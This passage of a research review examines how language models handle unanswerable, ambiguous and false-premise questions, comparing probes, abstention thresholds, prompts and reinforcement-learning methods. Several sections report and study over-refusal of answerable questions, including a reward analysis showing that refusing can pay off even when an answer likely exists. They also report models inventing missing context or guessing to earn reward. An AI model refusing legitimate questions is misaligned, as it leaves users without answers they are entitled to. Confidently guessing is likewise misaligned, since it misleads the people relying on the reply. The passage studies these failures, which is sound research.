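| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

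Each of the ten models asked a clarifying question in response to between 0.2% and 4.9% of ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it asked slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. When the prompt also included relevant Wikipedia passages, most models asked about ambiguous questions less often, and none asked more often.

Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity without acting on it, but the second column of figures weakens the claim that they recognise it. GPT-4.1 judged 76% of ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 52% of clear ones and 52% of questions rewritten to spell out a single reading. Under the normal-curve assumption used for refusals earlier, its judgments correspond to an AUROC of about 0.68, and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 0.67. Qwen2.5 14B is close to guessing. The better models can detect more ambiguity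 than they act on, but the gap is smaller than the figures of 76% and 0.3% suggest.

The models in the study by Goloburda and colleagues asked for clarification or declined to answer just as rarely, on between 0% and 3.5% of ambiguous questions. However, their prompt required a one-sentence reply containing only the answer, which discouraged clarifying questions.

### When information arrives over several turns

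A question in a conversation can start out incomplete and become answerable later, and a useful detector would register the change. Kamiński and colleagues tested this with 423 generated conversations about arithmetic problems, small Python functions and sentences describing data records. The user reveals one fact per turn, in random order. A turn counts as incomplete until all the essential facts have appeared, which gives 1,661 labelled stages. In about a fifth of the conversations, all the essential facts appear before the last turn, so the question does not always become answerable at the end.

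In one conversation, a baker makes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter and sells the rest for $2 each. The right answer is $108. Before the donation is mentioned, a model can calculate $144, which looks like a good answer.

The researchers applied probes trained on single questions, unchanged, to the conversations in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. These probes had transferred well within math and within passages, but in three of the models their AUROC on the conversations was 0.20 to 0.55 in the middle and late layers. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate incomplete stages as more complete than finished ones. AUROC was higher in the first one or two layers, at 0.77 to 0.85, but part of that signal comes from surface features of the text.

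In 74% to 98% of conversations, the single-question probes indicated too early that the information was sufficient, usually by one or two turns. This may be partly because an early turn such as "I made 6 trays of them" is not a question, so it differs from anything in the probes' training data. The model's own replies also contribute, since removing them from the context raised the best result for Granite 4.1 8B from 0.79 to 0.83.

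Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94, but this overstates how well they detect completeness. Early turns are usually incomplete and late ones usually complete, so a score based only on how far the conversation had progressed also reached 0.93. When the researchers compared only stages with the same turn number, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81. A classifier that used only the words of the user's messages reached 0.79. The activations therefore contain information about completeness, but the probes did not recover more of it than the word-based classifier did.

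These probes detect missing information rather than predict correctness, so their failure does not directly show that P(IK) would fail. The trained P(IK) score rose when a prompt included the article containing an answer, and it might also rise as a user supplies facts. To flag incomplete questions, it would also have to stay low while a plausible but premature answer is available, as in the muffin problem.

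In that conversation, even a probe trained on other conversations estimated only a 0.35 probability that information was missing after the third turn. Qwen3.5 9B calculated revenue from all 72 muffins, then corrected its answer to $108 when the user mentioned the donation. The four models answered too early 92% to 99% of the time when nothing prompted them to ask.

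## One detector or two in practice

Detecting missing information or a false premise helps only if the system responds usefully. Researchers have tried setting a separate threshold for each signal, telling the model to challenge false premises, using a probe to trigger abstention or a clarifying question, and training the model on unanswerable questions.

### Two thresholds

Wagner combined an answerability score s_A, read from the model's hidden state, with answer-confidence s_C. The system gives the model's answer only if both scores clear their thresholds:

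$$s_A \ge \tau_A \quad\text{and}\quad s_C \ge \tau_C$$

Two error rates and a coverage rate describe the result:

$$R_U = P(\text{answers} \mid \text{unanswerable})$$
$$R_W = P(\text{answers} \mid \text{answerable, model wrong})$$
$$\text{coverage} = P(\text{answers} \mid \text{answerable, model right})$$

R_U is the approval rate for unanswerable questions. Wagner capped R_U at 15% and R_W at 50%, and chose the thresholds that gave the highest coverage within those limits on one set of SelfAware questions. The 50% limit is loose, but the policy failed certification for every model when Wagner lowered that limit to 30% or 20%.

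To certify a policy, Wagner ran it on a second set of questions and computed an upper bound u for each error rate. If the policy wrongly answers k of n questions, u is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

A policy passes if the 95% upper bounds on two rates are both within their limits. The first rate is the share of unanswerable questions it answers, and the second is the share of the model's wrong answers it lets through. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two-threshold policy answered none of 41 unanswerable questions, so the upper bound u satisfies (1 − u)^41 = 0.05, which gives 7%. It let through 3 of 18 wrong answers, which gives an upper bound of 38%. Both bounds were within their limits, so the policy passed.

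Wagner then measured coverage on a third set and compared the policy with three others, one of which uses logistic regression to combine both signals into a single score. Parentheses mark policies that failed certification.

| Policy | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-confidence only | 12% | (38%) | 27% | 31% | (41%) |
| Answerability only | (50%) | (12%) | 55% | 44% | 35% |
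| Two thresholds | (62%) | (75%) | (100%) | 75% | 47% |
| Fused score | 88% | (75%) | (73%) | 81% | (47%) |

Neither signal does well alone on Llama, as the L shape in Wagner's scores suggests. A policy can answer at most two of the 41 questions (about 5%) if it is to be certified as meeting the 15% limit. Assuming normal curves, and given the gap between Llama's average confidence on right answers and on unanswerable questions, a confidence threshold that strict would pass only about a third of the right answers. An answerability threshold strict enough to block wrong answers also blocks many right ones.

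The Llama figures come from only 16 questions that the model answered correctly. The two-threshold policy let through 12 of them (75%), answer-confidence let through 5, and the fused score let through 13, just one more than the two-threshold policy. When Wagner repeated the whole two-threshold procedure on 100 random splits, Llama received a certificate in 68 of them and coverage averaged 59%, so the split that gave 75% was probably a favourable one. The three other models in this check received certificates in 18 to 32 splits.

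The two-threshold policy does less well in the other columns. It passed on only two of the five models, while each single-signal policy passed on three. The paper's results show that answerability alone also passed on Qwen2.5 14B, with two fewer right answers out of 17, although Wagner writes that only the two-threshold policy did.

The certification results bound both error rates for the fused score too, although Wagner also argues that fusion gives up separate guarantees for the two kinds of error. On Llama, the fused score's counts are identical to those of the two-threshold policy. Fusion does prevent the system from tightening one limit without affecting the other. It also hides the reason for a low score, which the system needs to choose between saying "I don't know" and explaining what is wrong with the question.

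A second signal can help even when every question has an answer. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) combined an entropy score with a correctness probe in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. On trivia questions, Qwen3 4B often gave the same answer in every sample, so semantic entropy was zero whether the answer was right or wrong. The probe still gave these answers different scores. It predicted errors better than entropy for Qwen (an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.84) but worse for Llama 3.2 3B (0.81 against 0.88). Across trivia and two medical datasets, the combined score usually ranked errors better and kept the error rate closer to its target. However, both signals predict wrong answers, and Phillips and colleagues tested no unanswerable questions.

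### Telling the model to challenge false premises

A developer could skip the second detector and tell the model to look for false premises. Wagner tried this on 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE by instructing the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering. An automatic check counted a reply as a challenge only if it explicitly denied the premise.

Wagner also gave the instruction for only 35% of questions, in one test the 35% that a hidden-state probe rated most suspect and in another a random 35%. The table gives the share of questions whose premise the model challenged.

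| Instruction given | Llama 3.1 8B, false premises | Llama 3.1 8B, sound | Qwen2.5 7B, false premises | Qwen2.5 7B, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| At random | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| When the probe flags the question | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

With the instruction always on, Llama challenged most false premises but also most sound ones. In one reply, it wrote that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Under the normal-curve assumption, these two rates imply an AUROC of 0.63, close to the 0.65 Llama reached when Wagner asked directly whether each premise was false. The instruction seems to make the model more likely to object, but no better at distinguishing false premises from sound ones.

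The probe makes the challenges more selective, though by less than the rough tripling of precision that Wagner claims. With equal numbers of sound and false-premise questions, the share of Llama's challenges aimed at false premises rises from 56% to 75%. If only a quarter of questions had a false premise, as in CREPE as a whole, and Llama challenged each kind of question at the same rates as before, that share would rise from 30% to 50%.

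A challenge must also identify the error correctly. Wagner used a language model to check the replies against CREPE's reference corrections. With the instruction always on, Llama gave a valid correction for 47% of false-premise questions and Qwen for 61%. Only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises passed the check. If that share also held when the probe selected the questions, Llama would explicitly and correctly challenge only about 22% of false premises. The true figure may be higher, because the check can reject a good correction that is worded differently from the reference.

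### A probe that triggers abstention or a question

Kamiński and colleagues replaced the model's answer to a single question with a fixed refusal whenever a probe estimated a more than 50% chance that the question was unanswerable. They trained the probe only on questions whose causes of unanswerability differed from those it was tested on. They tested it on 2,368 math, passage and known-unknown questions, and counted a reply as correct if it refused an unanswerable question or correctly answered an answerable one.

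| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 38% | 38% | 43% | 32% |
| One-line instruction to abstain | 64% | 61% | 66% | 58% |
| Probe | 59% | 53% | 61% | 52% |

The probe clearly improves on no intervention but scores 5 to 9 points lower than the one-line instruction in every model. Half of the questions are unanswerable, so a system that refused everything would score 50%, and the probe scores little better than that in Granite and Ministral.

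Most of the loss comes from the threshold, which did not work for new causes of unanswerability. No other single threshold fixed this in Qwen or Granite. Qwen's best result was 60%, below the 64% achieved with the instruction.

*You Only Pass Once* (2026) reports a similar problem. A probe trained to abstain on MuSiQue scored 0.744 on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, compared with 0.784 for a prompt with a calibrated threshold. In the variant examined most closely, the abstention score still separated questions with sufficient information from those without it, with an AUROC of 0.93, so poor ranking was not the cause.

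Kamiński and colleagues applied probes trained on one set of conversations to other conversations. When a probe flagged a turn, the system asked a clarifying question, and a simulated user supplied one of the missing facts. Between 74% and 88% of the flagged turns were incomplete, compared with 54% to 58% of turns flagged at random. The probes caught 68% to 90% of all incomplete turns.

The table shows how often each conversation ended in a correct result. Before the model gives its final answer, a recap restates everything the user has said.

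| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76% | 60% | 51% | 81% |
| Recap | 84% | 83% | 63% | 86% |
| Ask when the probe fires | 69% | 68% | 58% | 85% |
| Ask whenever information is missing | 72% | 68% | 66% | 86% |
| Ask at random | 51% | 54% | 30% | 58% |

Asking whenever the probe fired helped Granite and Gemma significantly, hurt Qwen significantly, and made no clear difference for Ministral. The recap, which needs no detector, did at least as well in every model.

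A better detector would not have changed much. Even when the system used the true labels to decide when to ask, success was at most 8 points higher than with the probe, and Qwen still did worse than with no intervention. Answering too early did little harm in this test because the models usually corrected themselves once they received the remaining facts, as Qwen did with the muffins. An early answer would do more harm if the user acted on it before mentioning the donation.

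The models also made poor use of the clarifications they received. Every model succeeded more often when the system kept asking until the user had no facts left to give, and Ministral reached 92%. A real system could not use this rule directly, because it would need to know how many facts the user holds, but the result suggests that more persistent questioning could help.

### How reasoning training affects abstention

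Prompts and probes leave the model unchanged. Developers can also change its training, but training aimed at better reasoning often makes it abstain less. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The datasets cover missing context, unclear intent, false premises, subjective questions, questions with no known answer and questions whose answers may have changed since training. A language model classified each reply as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

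Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they were built from, even on math and science problems, where their accuracy had improved. The reasoning models often invented the missing context.

Longer reasoning did not improve abstention. When the researchers raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but abstention stayed flat on one set of incomplete math problems and fell on another. The reasoning often expressed uncertainty that the final answer omitted. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both kinds of model without causing many more false refusals.

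Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the model Tülu 3 at successive stages of training. Training on example replies and human preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The next stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced abstention. If training rewards only correct answers, a model can get a reward by guessing but not by saying "I don't know".

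These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but at least one newer family shows a similar pattern. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested GPT 5.4 on 6,069 instructions for robots, each paired with an image, and found that it abstained less at higher reasoning settings. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that rewarding efficient reasoning made models better at abstaining on incomplete tasks.

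Reasoning models may still detect flaws in questions when they fail to act on them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that their internal states indicate whether a math problem is solvable even when they do not abstain. Du and Hu found that the direction for impossible questions is nearly perpendicular to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests, even before chat training. Pushing activations along the impossible-question direction made models more or less likely to point out the flaw. If the information is already there, training mainly has to connect it to the reply, which may take relatively few examples.

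### Adding unanswerable questions to training

To test how few unanswerable questions are needed in training, Shi and colleagues trained four models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems, with and without replacing 10% of them with unanswerable versions from SUM. The models earned 1 point for correctly answering an answerable problem or saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often each model refused unanswerable questions after training.

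| Model | SUM, without → with | UMWP, without → with | SelfAware, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

The larger models learned to refuse from unanswerable math problems alone, and also refused most of SelfAware's unanswerable questions. This could reflect strong transfer to a new cause of unanswerability, but a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything other than math would get the same result. Like R-Tuning, the study doesn't report a refusal rate for SelfAware's answerable questions, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

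The reward makes some over-refusal likely. Suppose that a question has a chance q of being unanswerable, as far as the model can detect, and that the model would answer it correctly with probability p if it were answerable. Answering earns (1 − q)p on average and refusing earns q, so refusing pays whenever

$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

For an easy question with p = 0.9, refusing has the higher expected reward only if q exceeds 47%. For a hard one with p = 0.1, the threshold drops to 9%, so refusing can be the better choice even when the question very likely has an answer. The reward therefore trains something like a single combined score, in which low expected correctness and low answerability both lead to "I don't know".

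On math problems with answers, most accuracy changes were small. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school problems, and three models lost 7 to 10 points on 40 competition problems. Accuracy dropped more as the share of unanswerable training problems grew. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy was 25%, compared with 36% when all of them had answers.

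Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, addressed over-refusal by subtracting a point when the model refused an answerable question. A refusal of an unanswerable one earned 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. If the model expects its explanation to be accepted, refusing now pays only when

$$q > \frac{1+p}{2+p}$$

The model should refuse only if the probability that the question is unanswerable exceeds 52% for the hard question or 66% for the easy one. Removing the penalty raised false refusals from 20% to 36%.

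They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on examples from a dozen AbstentionBench datasets, including FalseQA, then applied reinforcement learning with SUM problems. On a test drawn mostly from the same datasets, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9% to 68%. On two unseen benchmarks the gains were much smaller, from 30% to 40% on multiple-choice questions and from 82% to 91% on SelfAware's unanswerable questions.

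Unlike the SUM study, this one reports refusals of answerable questions for every test except SelfAware. The table uses these refusals to estimate how well refusing separated the two kinds of question before and after training, again assuming normal curves. The last three rows come from the unseen multiple-choice benchmark.

| Questions | Unanswerable refused | Answerable refused | Implied AUROC |
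|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 6% → 69% | 5% → 0.4% | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| Fact-checking | 12% → 73% | 47% → 50% | 0.22 → 0.67 |
| Popular facts | 36% → 61% | 9% → 12% | 0.76 → 0.85 |
| School and college exams | 15% → 15% | 5% → 3% | 0.68 → 0.74 |
| South Indian classical music | 40% → 46% | 35% → 39% | 0.53 → 0.55 |

Training made refusals almost perfectly selective in math, the subject of the reinforcement learning. Refusals were much less selective in fact-checking, even though the fine-tuning examples included false premises. One fact-checking question, for example, asks whether an apple tree gives us bananas or oranges. The model still refused half of the answerable fact-checking questions. Some selectivity carried over to popular facts, so the training taught more than a habit of refusing anything unfamiliar, but the gain on music was negligible.

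Zhai and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its performance on answerable questions, since accuracy on their main test rose from 49% to 57%. However, training without unanswerable questions raised accuracy to 68%, though that model refused only 4% of unanswerable questions. Teaching the model to abstain therefore reduced the accuracy gain by about 10 points. Prompting the original model with five worked examples, one of them unanswerable, achieved much of the effect without training, raising refusals from 9% to 59%.

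Another option is to penalise wrong answers during training, which requires no unanswerable questions. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and "I don't know" scores zero, answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being correct, p, exceeds λ/(1 + λ). *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this on school math problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a penalty at 80% of a critical value, the model abstained on only 3% of held-out problems, compared with 2% before training, because its accuracy rose past the break-even point before it learned to abstain. Too large a penalty can make a model stop answering almost entirely, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives conditions under which this happens.

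Most newer methods also train on a narrow range of questions. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), for example, rewards a model most for asking about a missing premise, less for giving a conditional answer and least for abstaining. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) reviews six methods, including this one and Abstain-R1, and finds that all focus on missing premises, checkable answers or the limits of a model's ability.

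False premises remain difficult in some of this work. *TIAR* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train models to abstain, compares several methods on AbstentionBench datasets. Some of the models it reports on abstained on every known-unknown question but on fewer than half of the false-premise questions.
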